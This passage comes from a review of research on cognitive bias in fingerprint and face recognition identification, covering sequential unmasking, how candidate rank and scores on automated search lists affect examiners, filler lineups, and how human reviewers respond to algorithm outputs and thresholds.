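| First examiner's conclusion, from the laboratory's file | 4 | 3 | 5 | The verifier does not see it before finishing |

The user should adjust these numbers to the case. A very poor latent, for example, could score 5 for subjectivity. The research behind the suggested numbers is also uneven. Quigley-McBride and colleagues give the type of crime a biasing power of 4. They list Hall and Player's experiment among the studies that demonstrated its effect, but that experiment found no clear effect on examiners' decisions.

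A laboratory may set a cut-off above which examiners never receive an item, but it can't base the cut-off on biasing power alone. A maximum of 3 would exclude both the confession and the exemplar, leaving the examiner with nothing to compare. A cut-off for irrelevance makes more sense. It would probably allow the search ranks, since Quigley-McBride and colleagues presume that the examiner eventually needs them, although the ranks add nothing to the ridge detail.

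They also recommend keeping one worksheet per case, which the intake manager or each analyst fills in. If the examiner can read a row about a confession, the worksheet gives her the information it is supposed to control. The case manager should therefore keep the full version and give her a copy with only the items she may see.

### What examiners change after seeing an exemplar

*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) provides the best evidence on changed markup. In the study, 170 practising examiners were each given 22 pairs of prints, 17 from the same finger and five from different fingers, but were not told the proportions. The software showed the latent alone until the examiner had marked it and judged its value, then displayed the exemplar and recorded every later change to the markup.

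Across 2,957 comparisons, examiners kept 87% of the minutiae they had first marked exactly where they were, moved 6% and deleted 7%. They also added new ones equal to 17% of the original number. The changes depended heavily on the pair and the conclusion:

| Pair and conclusion | Comparisons with minutiae added or deleted | Minutiae added, relative to the original number | Original minutiae deleted |
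|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger, identified | 90.3% | 21.1% | 7.9% |
| Same finger, inconclusive | 55.8% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| Same finger, wrongly excluded | 40.8% | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| Different fingers, inconclusive | 23.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Different fingers, correctly excluded | 28.1% | 4.6% | 3.2% |

Even when examiners reached no conclusion, they added minutiae nearly three times as often if the prints came from the same finger. They did not know which pairs matched, so the matching exemplars had probably drawn their attention to real detail they had missed or not bothered to mark. But a similar exemplar from a different finger can lead examiners to see features that are not there.

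In the study's one false identification, the examiner first marked 17 minutiae in the latent, then deleted 16, moved the other, added 13 new ones, and rated the comparison easy. Of the ten other examiners who received the pair, eight excluded it and two called it inconclusive. The examiner who made the error had kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons, which suggests careless work in general. Extensive changes are a poor test of whether a particular identification is wrong, because other examiners sometimes made them before reaching a correct one. They may be more useful for finding examiners whose work needs review, since 32 of the 170 examiners made half of all the deletions.

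In 140 of the identifications, the examiner relied on eight or fewer corresponding minutiae, and in 93 of those, the examiner had added at least one after seeing the exemplar. This does not prove that the added minutiae caused the decision. *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* raises the possibility that examiners decide quickly and then mark more features to document the conclusion. Either way, a chart made after the comparison is weak evidence of what the latent showed on its own. According to *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints*, the minutiae that examiners added or deleted also tended to be those that other examiners marked least consistently.

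Seeing an exemplar can also change an examiner's view of whether the latent is usable. In a study by Ulery and colleagues, examiners who had judged a latent good enough to exclude people but not to identify anyone still identified it 26% of the time when they compared it with a print from the same finger.

In a covert study of working examiners, Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues tested whether seeing an exemplar affects judgments of a latent's suitability. Some examiners judged the latent alone, and others saw it beside a matching or a non-matching exemplar. Those who saw a non-matching exemplar were more likely to judge the latent suitable than those who saw it alone, and those who saw a matching exemplar were less likely to. Both effects persisted for latents of very high or very low quality, and both were weaker among professionally certified examiners.

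These effects may come from how the researchers measured suitability rather than from examiners seeing the latent differently. Examiners who had an exemplar didn't rate suitability on the scale the others used. Instead, the researchers inferred it from the examiners' conclusions, counting a match or a non-match as "suitable" and an inconclusive answer as "questionable". One clear difference can justify an exclusion, so an examiner can exclude a non-matching exemplar even if the latent is too poor to identify anybody, and the researchers would count that latent as suitable. If the exemplar matches, the examiner has to find enough agreement for an identification, and otherwise the same latent counts as questionable.

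In a second experiment, examiners who knew that a colleague had found a latent unsuitable were more likely to agree, but knowing that a colleague had found it suitable had no such effect. The third experiment was more reassuring, because examiners who believed that a colleague had already made an identification in a major case still tended to reject the latents that others had judged unsuitable in a neutral setting.

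### Whether the procedure improves decisions

The evidence that exemplars change what examiners record is much stronger than the evidence that LSU reduces errors. No published trial appears to have compared practising fingerprint examiners' error rates with and without LSU. Ulery and colleagues found error rates similar to those in their earlier accuracy study, but the two studies differed mainly in that only the later one required examiners to mark features, so comparing them provides little evidence about how the order of work affects errors.

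The lack of evidence has been an issue since 2008. Jeffrey Wells, a forensic biologist, replied to Krane and colleagues that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysts, so a laboratory that adopted sequential unmasking would not know whether the method had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, added that several of the studies Krane and colleagues cited had tested only students, and that introducing a remedy too early might cause worse problems.

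Krane and colleagues answered that other sciences routinely use blind procedures and that sequential unmasking cost virtually nothing. They also cited Dror and Charlton's experiment as showing a false positive rate of at least one in 48. That rate is a poor argument for sequential unmasking because the one error occurred on a pair presented without added information, so withholding case details could not have prevented it.

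A small handwriting experiment that L. S. Miller published in 1984 offers them better support. Twelve trained people, four of them already qualified to testify, compared three forged cheques with known handwriting. Of the six who received biasing case information and only the suspect's writing, four wrongly concluded that he had signed the cheques. The other six received writing from three people and no case information, and all six correctly eliminated all three as the signer. But Miller changed the case information and the number of writers together, and did not test whether recording the evidence first would have helped.

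The most direct test of sequencing, from forensic psychology, showed no benefit. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, defend an experiment in which 308 laypeople, briefed on the task, judged a fictitious offender's risk of committing another crime. The participants used a standard scoring tool and then gave their own judgement. One group received only relevant information, a second also received irrelevant information before using the tool, and a third received it afterwards. The irrelevant information biased the judgements equally whether it came before or after the tool.

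Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, who had helped to develop LSU-E and its worksheet, published a critique. According to Oberlader and Verschuere, the critique contained three main objections. LSU-E tells laboratories to exclude irrelevant information, but the experiment only delayed it. The participants learned the correct score after using the tool, which does not happen in practice. And the experiment did not measure how the participants' thinking changed as they worked.

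Oberlader and Verschuere replied that risk assessors have little guidance on what is relevant, so in practice they often use information that isn't. The two researchers had revealed the correct score so that all participants would start their own judgement from the same point. They accepted that they had not measured the process, and agreed that researchers still need to test experts, the documentation of changes and LSU-E as a whole.

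The second objection is the most damaging. Sequencing is supposed to protect the first analysis, here the score from the tool, but every participant then learned the correct score, so any such protection would have been lost. Both groups had also read the irrelevant information before making the final judgement. The result is still a useful warning for fingerprint laboratories that an examiner who learns of a confession after marking the latent, but before deciding whether the prints match, has protected only her markup.

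Whether LSU makes examiners more accurate also matters in court. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed procedures to reduce bias. If the procedures do not make her more accurate, she does not deserve the extra weight. For now, the strongest reason to use LSU is that it preserves the first reading of the latent print, so others can check how much the candidate influenced the second.

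### Second looks, time and software

Some examiners object that a good comparison has to go back and forth. The exemplar may show an examiner that what she took for one ridge is two, or help her locate a minutia she had noticed but could not place exactly. The results for matching pairs support this objection. A rule against all changes would discard real evidence, and none of the three versions of the procedure includes such a rule.

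A strict limit on changes to confident readings would also be hard to apply. Ulery and colleagues asked examiners to mark an area as clear only if they were certain which minutiae it did and did not contain, yet in 72% of identifications they later changed minutiae in clear areas. A laboratory that sent every such case to a second examiner would have to review most of its identifications. The changes were partly due to habit, because some examiners normally mark only enough features to show that a latent is usable before comparing it. A laboratory should therefore train its staff to mark latents fully before it enforces a limit, and then look first at the examiners who make unusually many changes.

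The claim that the procedure adds almost no work is more plausible for DNA, where the analyst does much the same tasks in a different order, than for fingerprints, where marking every latent in detail takes time. Ulery and colleagues did not think standardised documentation had to be compulsory in every case. A busy laboratory could require the full record only for difficult latents, but the examiner has to decide that a latent is difficult before she sees a candidate, because after that she can no longer make an independent record.

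Detailed marking may also affect the decision. On 83 pairs that Ulery and colleagues used in both studies, examiners who had to mark features identified 24% of the matching latents they had first rated as good only for exclusion, while examiners who did not have to mark features identified 3%. The extra identifications were correct, but marking could also lead examiners to convince themselves of false ones.

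Some search software displays the top candidate beside the latent as soon as the search ends. The examiner can still save a complete markup before she submits the search, and a colleague can open the results and remove the ranks and scores. An examiner who works alone will see the ranking, but her earlier record will be intact. Developers could make the software require a complete markup before showing a candidate, as Ulery and colleagues did by adapting a comparison tool that many American agencies already use. An examiner who sees the candidate before recording anything can't recover her first impression by marking the latent again, so the laboratory should give the latent to someone who has not seen the candidate.

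## Reviewing a ranked list of fingerprint candidates

An examiner who has saved her markup of the latent print still has to decide how to work through the candidates. *First impressions matter* reports that no vendor has ever marketed an AFIS as able to determine who left a partial print, and it compares the software to an internet search engine. People who use search engines seldom look far past the first few results, and an examiner may do the same.

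### What the examiner sees and when she stops

Gibb and Riemen (2023) report in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* that examiners typically compare the latent print with the top 10 to 20 candidates. The laboratory decides the length of the list, the order of the candidates and what appears beside each exemplar. The Dutch national police, whose system Gibb and Riemen describe, show a file number and a similarity score but no names.

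The laboratory also needs a rule for when examiners should stop reviewing candidates. In the Mayfield case, Terry Green followed the FBI's usual practice and stopped once he had identified the fourth candidate. If nothing near the top matches, an examiner may be tempted to give up early. Gibb and Riemen warn that if the software puts 95% of the matches it finds in first place, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them.

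Examiners also differ in what they accept as a possible match. At the Houston laboratory, one examiner reported a preliminary association from 13.3% of AFIS results and another from 27.1%, according to CSAFE. Some of that gap may come from differences in the prints they received.

Even a careful review of the whole list can't find a person the software left off. In a set of test prints described by CSAFE (2025), examiners reported no match for 41%, although the source was in the database. Only two of these misses happened when AFIS had returned the right candidate, so nearly all of them came from the search. The Dutch police therefore repeat any search that finds no match. A second examiner marks the latent's features again and runs a new search, and if that fails too, a third examiner does the same.

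When examiners fail to identify the source of a print, an innocent person can stay in prison. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* counts 23 cases in which examiners missed an identification because nobody had given them a suitable candidate. In one, examiners excluded James Blackmon as the source of a print from the bathroom where a murder took place, but did not find out whose it was. Blackmon was convicted in 1988 and exonerated in 2019 after examiners reported that the print belonged to James Leach.

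### Moving the true match down the list

*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a candidate's rank affects examiners. The researchers gave 23 latent print examiners 3,680 AFIS lists, averaging 15 candidates each, as part of their normal casework. Only some of the lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed first, close to first, close to last or last.

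The position of the matching print in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or wrongly called it inconclusive. False identifications were more likely at the top, and examiners made them even when the correct match was further down. Such an error accuses an innocent person and misses the true source. An examiner who stops at her first identification never sees the correct match below it, which might have made her doubt her decision.

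*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), the project's grant report, adds that the effect of position was especially clear for shorter comparison times and that the matching print's score had no effect. Examiners also spent longer on whichever print was at the top, according to the summary in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. The most likely explanation is that examiners expected to find the match near the top and looked there most carefully. An examiner who has learned from thousands of searches that candidate 14 is almost never the source has little reason to study it closely.

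The finding about missed matches is stronger than the one about false identifications because the researchers chose where to place each matching print in the list. The finding about false identifications depends on how they ordered the other candidates. If they kept the software's order, the top candidate also most resembled the latent print, which could explain some of the errors. Stewart and Kukucka's summary describes the order as random, which would rule out this explanation.

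The study's 55,200 comparisons are also less informative than the same number from a larger group would be, because only 23 people made them. False identifications are rare, so one careless examiner can make most of them. However, the researchers ran the experiment within normal casework, which few experiments on examiner bias have done. Their result weakens one of the Inspector General's arguments about the Mayfield error, that examiners who know how many searches fail will not be swayed by the list. It doesn't show that rank influenced Green, who chose the fourth candidate.

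### How often examiners accept a close non-match

Itiel Dror and the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin warned in 2010 that the close non-matches returned by large national databases were likely to increase wrong identifications. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) reviews early results from later research on how examiners judge particular pairs. A 2012 study by Langenburg and others, which included five close non-matches, found a false positive rate of 2.2% among 158 experts. Neumann and colleagues then found a more deceptive pair, which 11 of 124 examiners wrongly identified as a match. Liu and colleagues gave the same pair to 29 experienced examiners, and three made the same mistake.

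Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu reused that pair, along with a new one, in a mandatory proficiency test that 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies completed. The last two rows of the table show their results, from Duke Law's *fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020).

| Test | Pair | False identifications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumann and colleagues | Reused pair | 11 of 124 | 8.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Reused pair | 3 of 29 | 10.3% |
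| Koehler and Liu | Reused pair | 17 of 107 | 15.9% |
| Koehler and Liu | New pair | 27 of 96 | 28.1% |

Koehler and Liu's two rates have 95% confidence intervals of 9.5% to 24.2% and 19.4% to 38.2%. Because the test was mandatory, agencies that feared doing badly could not opt out. But two pairs can't show how often examiners make false identifications in casework. That rate also depends on how often a search produces a candidate this misleading.

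The newest large accuracy study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), found a far lower rate. It tested 156 practising examiners on pairs of prints from searches of the FBI's current database. Those searches cover 1.28 billion fingers, compared with 580 million in the 2011 study by Ulery and colleagues, according to Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022). Each examiner was assigned 80 pairs from different people and 20 from the same finger. The examiners did not know the proportions and could not skip a pair or change the order, according to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026).

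| Decision | Same finger (2,830 responses) | Different people (11,394 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

One participant made most of the false identifications, and no two examiners made the same one, but examiners repeated one another's wrong exclusions 15% of the time. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the bigger database had raised the rate of false identifications. They suggest that the precautions some agencies take with the candidates it returns may be working.

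These results don't contradict Koehler and Liu's. A 0.2% average across 151 non-matching pairs can include a very high rate on a few exceptional pairs. The examiners in the 2025 study judged one pair at a time, so the study can't show whether a ranked list would have changed their decisions.

Examiners rarely practise on close non-matches, because laboratories have no ready supply. Eldridge and colleagues set out to build one by searching several countries' databases with prints from 100 donors. Experts on the project listed areas where they expected lookalikes, including clusters of ridge endings that all point the same way and deltas (where ridges from three directions meet) with many small minutiae. They also looked for small ambiguous features, like one near the bottom of the Madrid print that could be either a tiny enclosure or a dot. An examiner relying on areas like these has reason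 to want more agreement between the prints before making an identification.

### How much first place is worth

A laboratory that hides the ranking discards useful information. In NIST's tests of latent print software, the best system ranked the right person first 99.3% of the time, according to ID Tech Wire (2026), so an examiner could reasonably ask why she should ignore the ranking.

The 99.3% applies only when the database contains the true source. The chance that the first candidate is the source is therefore:

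P(first candidate is the source) = P(source is in the database) × P(he ranks first if he is in it)

The second factor depends on the print. Suppose that when the person who left a poor latent print is in the database, the software ranks him first in 70% of searches and between second and twentieth in another 10%. The last column shows how likely he is to be further down the list once the examiner has correctly ruled out the first candidate.

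| Chance that the source is in the database | First candidate is the source (99.3% system) | First candidate is the source (poor latent) | Source is 2nd to 20th, after ruling out the first (poor latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 63% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% | 14% | 2% |

If there is an even chance that the source of the print is in the database, even the best system's first candidate will be wrong half the time. Ranking first makes a candidate more likely than the others on the list to be the source, but it doesn't establish that any of them left the print. A high score, or a large gap between the first and second scores, is better evidence that one of them did, if the laboratory has tested how often such scores belong to the true source on prints of similar quality.

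The last column helps an examiner decide whether to stop after rejecting the first candidate. If the source was probably in the database, stopping there would miss him in about one search in four. If he probably wasn't, the remaining 19 comparisons will rarely find anyone, although in a murder case a 2% chance may be worth the time.

The reliability of an identification also depends on the examiner's error rate. In the middle row, the first candidate for a poor latent has a 35% chance of being the source. If examiners identify 62.6% of true sources and 0.2% of wrong candidates, as in the 2025 study, an identification is correct more than 99% of the time. If the error rate for every wrong candidate were 28.1%, as it was for Koehler and Liu's new pair, that would fall to about 55%. Real searches lie between the two, and the examiner can't tell from the rank whether a wrong candidate is ordinary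 or exceptionally deceptive.

An examiner can use rank to decide which candidate to compare first. Rank should not lower the amount of agreement she requires between the prints, because the software computed it from the same ridges she is about to examine, and counting both would overstate the evidence.

### Shuffling, hiding scores and shortening the list

Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch police were considering removing the scores and shuffling the candidates, and say that this needs more research. Removing only the scores is easy but may achieve little. Shuffling is more promising, because the order of the candidates affected the examiners in the 2012 study and the scores did not.

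Shuffling the list slows the examiner down when the source is on it. An examiner who stops at the first identification usually needs only one comparison in the software's order, but would need an average of 10.5 in a shuffled list of 20. When the source is not on the list, she has to compare all 20 in either order.

Shuffling could also do harm if the laboratory lets examiners stop early. When a list contains both the true source and a close non-match, good software usually ranks the source first. Shuffling puts the non-match ahead of the source half the time, and an examiner who accepts it and stops will never see the source. A laboratory that shuffles its lists should require examiners to review every candidate before identifying anyone. This rule would be useful even without shuffling, because it addresses the errors in which the correct match was further down the list.

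A shorter list gives the examiner fewer chances to make a mistake. If she had a 0.2% chance of wrongly identifying each candidate, independently of the others, a list of 20 wrong candidates would produce a false identification about 4% of the time and a list of five about 1%. Both figures are probably too high for most examiners, since one person made most of the errors on which the 0.2% is based. Shortening the list also removes the less similar candidates, whom she is least likely to identify wrongly, and it sometimes removes the true source.

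A minimum score can help more than a shorter list because it allows a search to return no candidates. ID Tech Wire reports that the leading system in NIST's tests missed 4.85% of the sources when set so that only 1% of searches for people not in the database returned a candidate. That test used a US Defense Department set of 5,257 latents and about 1.6 million people. A laboratory could use such a setting for routine cases and a longer list for serious ones, where missing one source in 20 may be unacceptable. It would first need to check the miss rate on its own prints, since a larger database or poorer latents could raise it a lot.

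The Dutch police also separate the person who reviews the list from those who make the identification. If the reviewer finds a likely match, two other examiners each analyse the latent and only then see the exemplar the reviewer chose. They don't work from the list, so its order can't influence them directly. But they receive only prints for which a colleague has already found a likely match, so they have good reason to expect one.

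### Adding known-innocent fillers

An evidence lineup, also called the filler-control method, places the suspect's print among fillers, which are prints from people known to be innocent. The examiner does not know which print is the suspect's, so knowing about a confession can't bias her towards it. If she picks a filler, the laboratory learns at once that she has made a mistake, whereas a false identification in ordinary casework may stay hidden for years.

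*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) tested the method on 347 undergraduates and then on 105 forensic science students. All watched a training video of about two and a half minutes and judged eight sets of prints, four of which contained a match. Some compared each latent print with the suspect's print alone, and others compared it with a lineup of the suspect's print and three filler prints that closely resembled the latent.

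| Decision | Undergraduates, suspect alone | Undergraduates, lineup | Forensic students, suspect alone | Forensic students, lineup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the guilty suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Matched an innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Matched a filler when the suspect was innocent | Not possible | 60.1% | Not possible | 53.1% |
| Correctly matched nobody | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |

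The lineup protected innocent suspects and made a match to the suspect more trustworthy. When undergraduates were at least 91% confident in such a match, they were right 92.6% of the time with a lineup and 75.3% without one. But with a lineup they also missed many more guilty suspects, and their "no match" answers were weaker evidence of innocence.

Undergraduates who used the lineup were about 28 percentage points more confident in their matches than their accuracy justified, while those who saw only the suspect's print were almost perfectly calibrated. The forensic students showed a similar difference. The researchers had expected participants to become less overconfident as they learned of their mistakes, but eight sets gave them little time to learn, and people tend to be more overconfident on harder tasks.

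The students could answer only "match" or "no match", while a trained examiner can call a comparison inconclusive, so their error rates are a poor guide to casework. The pattern of errors is more relevant to database searches. When the suspect was innocent, students using the lineup wrongly declared a match 73.3% of the time, about twice as often as those who saw only his print. The lineup still protected him because most of those wrong matches were to fillers. An AFIS list also contains several similar prints, but none are known fillers, so any wrong match can put an innocent person under investigation.

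A laboratory could add fillers after the search, when it passes the chosen candidate to another examiner. It can't take them from further down the same list, because one of those prints may belong to the true source. The fillers also have to resemble the latent about as closely as the candidate's print does, or the candidate's will stand out. Similar prints from an unrelated database of people who could not have been at the scene would meet both conditions, but finding them would require a second search in every case.

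## Reviewing face recognition candidates

A fingerprint candidate list goes to a trained examiner, but a face recognition list may go to whoever ran the search. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Across seven federal agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches.

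People easily match photographs of someone they know but are much worse with strangers, so the everyday ability to recognise faces is not a good reason for an agency to leave reviewers untrained. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

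### Accuracy without the computer's answer

A candidate list is harder still, because the software selects wrong faces that resemble the person being searched for. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, built lists from Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, commercial software returned the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with the applicant's previous passport photograph. Participants saw the faces in random order, without scores, and had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say the applicant was absent.

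| Group | People tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The time limit does not explain the poor results, because students in an earlier experiment had no time limit and were right about only 45% of the adult applicants.

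The review staff checked about 60 such lists a day at work, yet they did no better than the untrained group. Accuracy did not rise with years in the job either. Among the review staff and examiners together, individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

The examiners did better because they chose the wrong face less often. When the applicant was in the list, they were as likely as the others to say the applicant was missing. With only seven examiners, the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 53% to 85%. The experiment also can't show whether their advantage came from training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability.

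The photographs met passport standards, so they were much better than the ones police reviewers usually have. But the two pictures of an adult applicant were almost ten years apart on average, which made the comparison harder than one with a recent mugshot.

One unexpected result supports the idea that large databases make the reviewer's job harder. People are usually worse at matching faces of ethnicities other than their own, but these participants did slightly better with non-white applicants (52.3% correct) than with white ones (48.1%). White and colleagues suggest that the software found closer lookalikes for white applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, though they did not design the experiment to test this.

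Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested novices and professional reviewers on candidate lists of different lengths. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, report that both groups made more errors on longer lists. An agency that asks for 50 candidates to avoid missing the right one therefore makes reviewer error more likely.

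### How the computer's answer changes the reviewer's

Most experiments on the influence of face recognition software use single pairs of faces, as at a passport gate. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) labelled pairs on the screen as the same person or two different people. Participants were less accurate when the label was wrong. The researchers thought the labels might have drawn attention away from the faces.

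In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested that explanation on 376 volunteers. The volunteers rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw every pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and half of the labels were wrong.

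The labels changed reviewers' criterion, which is how much likeness a person requires before calling two faces the same. A label shifted ratings by a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person". The labels did not reduce sensitivity, the ability to tell true pairs from false ones, which should fall when a reviewer is distracted. Telling reviewers to look harder would therefore not solve the problem, since they were already looking.

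Howard and colleagues told some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person. The volunteers said they trusted computers more, but the labels influenced them equally in both cases. Software may therefore bias a reviewer in the same way that a detective's identification would.

Labels that are wrong half the time don't resemble the output of modern software well, so Carragher and Hancock based theirs on a real algorithm. In five experiments, participants judged 84 face pairs alone and then another 84 with the algorithm's answer displayed. The algorithm classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers reversed some of its answers to create errors. In the first four experiments, they reversed the answers for the pairs closest to the algorithm's threshold.

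| What participants saw | Algorithm alone | People alone | People with the algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Answer and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Good algorithm, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Good algorithm, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Poor algorithm, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor algorithm, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
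| Errors on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

People were more accurate with a good algorithm's help, but always less accurate than the algorithm alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones. The result in the seventh row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on human review. The researchers made the algorithm give wrong answers on pairs that about 90% or more of people had judged correctly without help, and accuracy on those pairs still fell.

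The poor algorithm did not lower people's accuracy, even when nobody had told them how bad it was. They may have noticed that it was wrong about faces they found easy. A reviewer of police searches has less chance to notice an algorithm's errors, because she seldom finds out whether a candidate was the right person.

Based on these figures, a passport office might do better to let the algorithm decide. That conclusion doesn't extend to a police force, because with the threshold at zero, the software makes no decision that a reviewer could follow. The participants also worked with fairly good photographs, and half of the pairs showed the same person.

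### Scores or yes-or-no answers

Carragher and Hancock found no reliable benefit from adding a similarity score to the algorithm's answer. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), participants rated each of 160 pairs of faces twice, first alone and then with help from a real algorithm that made no mistakes on the set. One group of 54 people saw the algorithm's similarity scores, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Only 10% of the pairs showed different people, to reflect how rarely travellers carry somebody else's passport.

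Seeing the algorithm's scores improved people's accuracy about as much as seeing only its yes-or-no answers, and nobody in either group reached the algorithm's 100%. But those who saw only yes-or-no answers became more likely to say "match", so they missed more mismatches. Their confidence also rose as much on pairs near the threshold as on clear ones. People who saw the scores changed their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing scores instead of bare decisions.

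The two groups came from consecutive experiments, so the researchers did not assign people to them at random. More importantly for police work, every score in the experiment was consistent with the correct answer. When police search for somebody who is not in the database, the highest score always belongs to the wrong person, so the recommendation suits border checks better than criminal investigations.

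The balance of true and false pairs also differs between border checks and police searches. A border officer who sees hundreds of genuine passports gets used to saying "match", while most of the faces on a police candidate list belong to the wrong people. According to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, studies have given mixed results on whether people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. They have more consistently found that people shift their threshold for saying "match" to favor whichever answer is usually right.

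### Random scores and invented histories

Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, more closely resembles a police search because its 149 lay participants each looked for a robber among three candidates. In one task, the candidates had randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, which 148 people completed, they had randomly assigned personal histories.

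| Detail beside the candidate | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the robbery | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked to people but had no detectable effect on whom they picked. With 110 people picking, the 95% confidence interval for the top candidate's share of picks runs from about 26% to 43%, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A criminal record clearly made people more likely to pick a candidate, but the overall effect of the histories on similarity ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

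Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that their design can't establish whether a criminal record biases reviewers more than a score does, because the race of the faces also differed between the two tasks. All the faces in the score task were white, all those in the history task were Black, and most participants were white. People tend to find faces of another ethnicity harder to compare, and harder comparisons leave more room for bias.

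Many participants also seem to have paid little attention. At the end, the researchers asked them which of six statements about the candidates were true. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. The researchers had planned to exclude everyone else, but kept them when they saw how many had failed. Inattention would normally weaken the effect of the details, so it may have hidden an effect of the scores on picks. It may also explain why 22 people picked a man who was in prison during the robbery. Perhaps some of them noticed the word "prison" but missed the date.

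None of the candidates was the robber, so the 74% of participants who picked a face in the score task and the 57% who did in the history task were all wrong. The experiment therefore did not test whether a score helps people find the right person when he is among the candidates. The candidates were also not very good lookalikes. The researchers found them with an ordinary reverse image search, and only one received an average similarity rating above the middle of the scale.

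### Why stricter thresholds leave harder errors

A high threshold removes most false matches before anyone reviews them, but those that remain are harder to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They ran four commercial algorithms on good photographs of about 2,000 people and found pairs of different people that each algorithm would wrongly match at a given threshold. They sorted the pairs into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair could pass. The loosest band covered false match rates from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the strictest from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

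The researchers showed 801 untrained reviewers 12 pairs each, nine of different people and three of the same person. The reviewers saw only the faces, not the algorithm's scores or decisions. They accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest. They were cautious overall, since they did not accept a third of the true pairs.

The increase occurs because raising the threshold discards the false matches with the lowest similarity scores and keeps those with the highest. But human judgments of likeness match the algorithm's scores only loosely. If the two matched exactly, reviewers would find the remaining errors almost impossible to catch. For pairs of different people, Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of -0.27 between the algorithm's score and the share of participants who told the two apart. This partial disagreement may be why even untrained reviewers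 rejected about 80% of the false matches in the strictest band.

A stricter threshold still leaves fewer errors in total. Suppose software compares a million pairs of different people. At a threshold of one in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them leave 85. At one in 100,000, it produces ten, and reviewers who accept 21% leave about two. Both totals are probably too high for photographs this good, because the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each band. An agency should not lower its threshold to make the reviewer's job easier, but it should expect her to catch a smaller share of the errors that reach her when the threshold is stricter.

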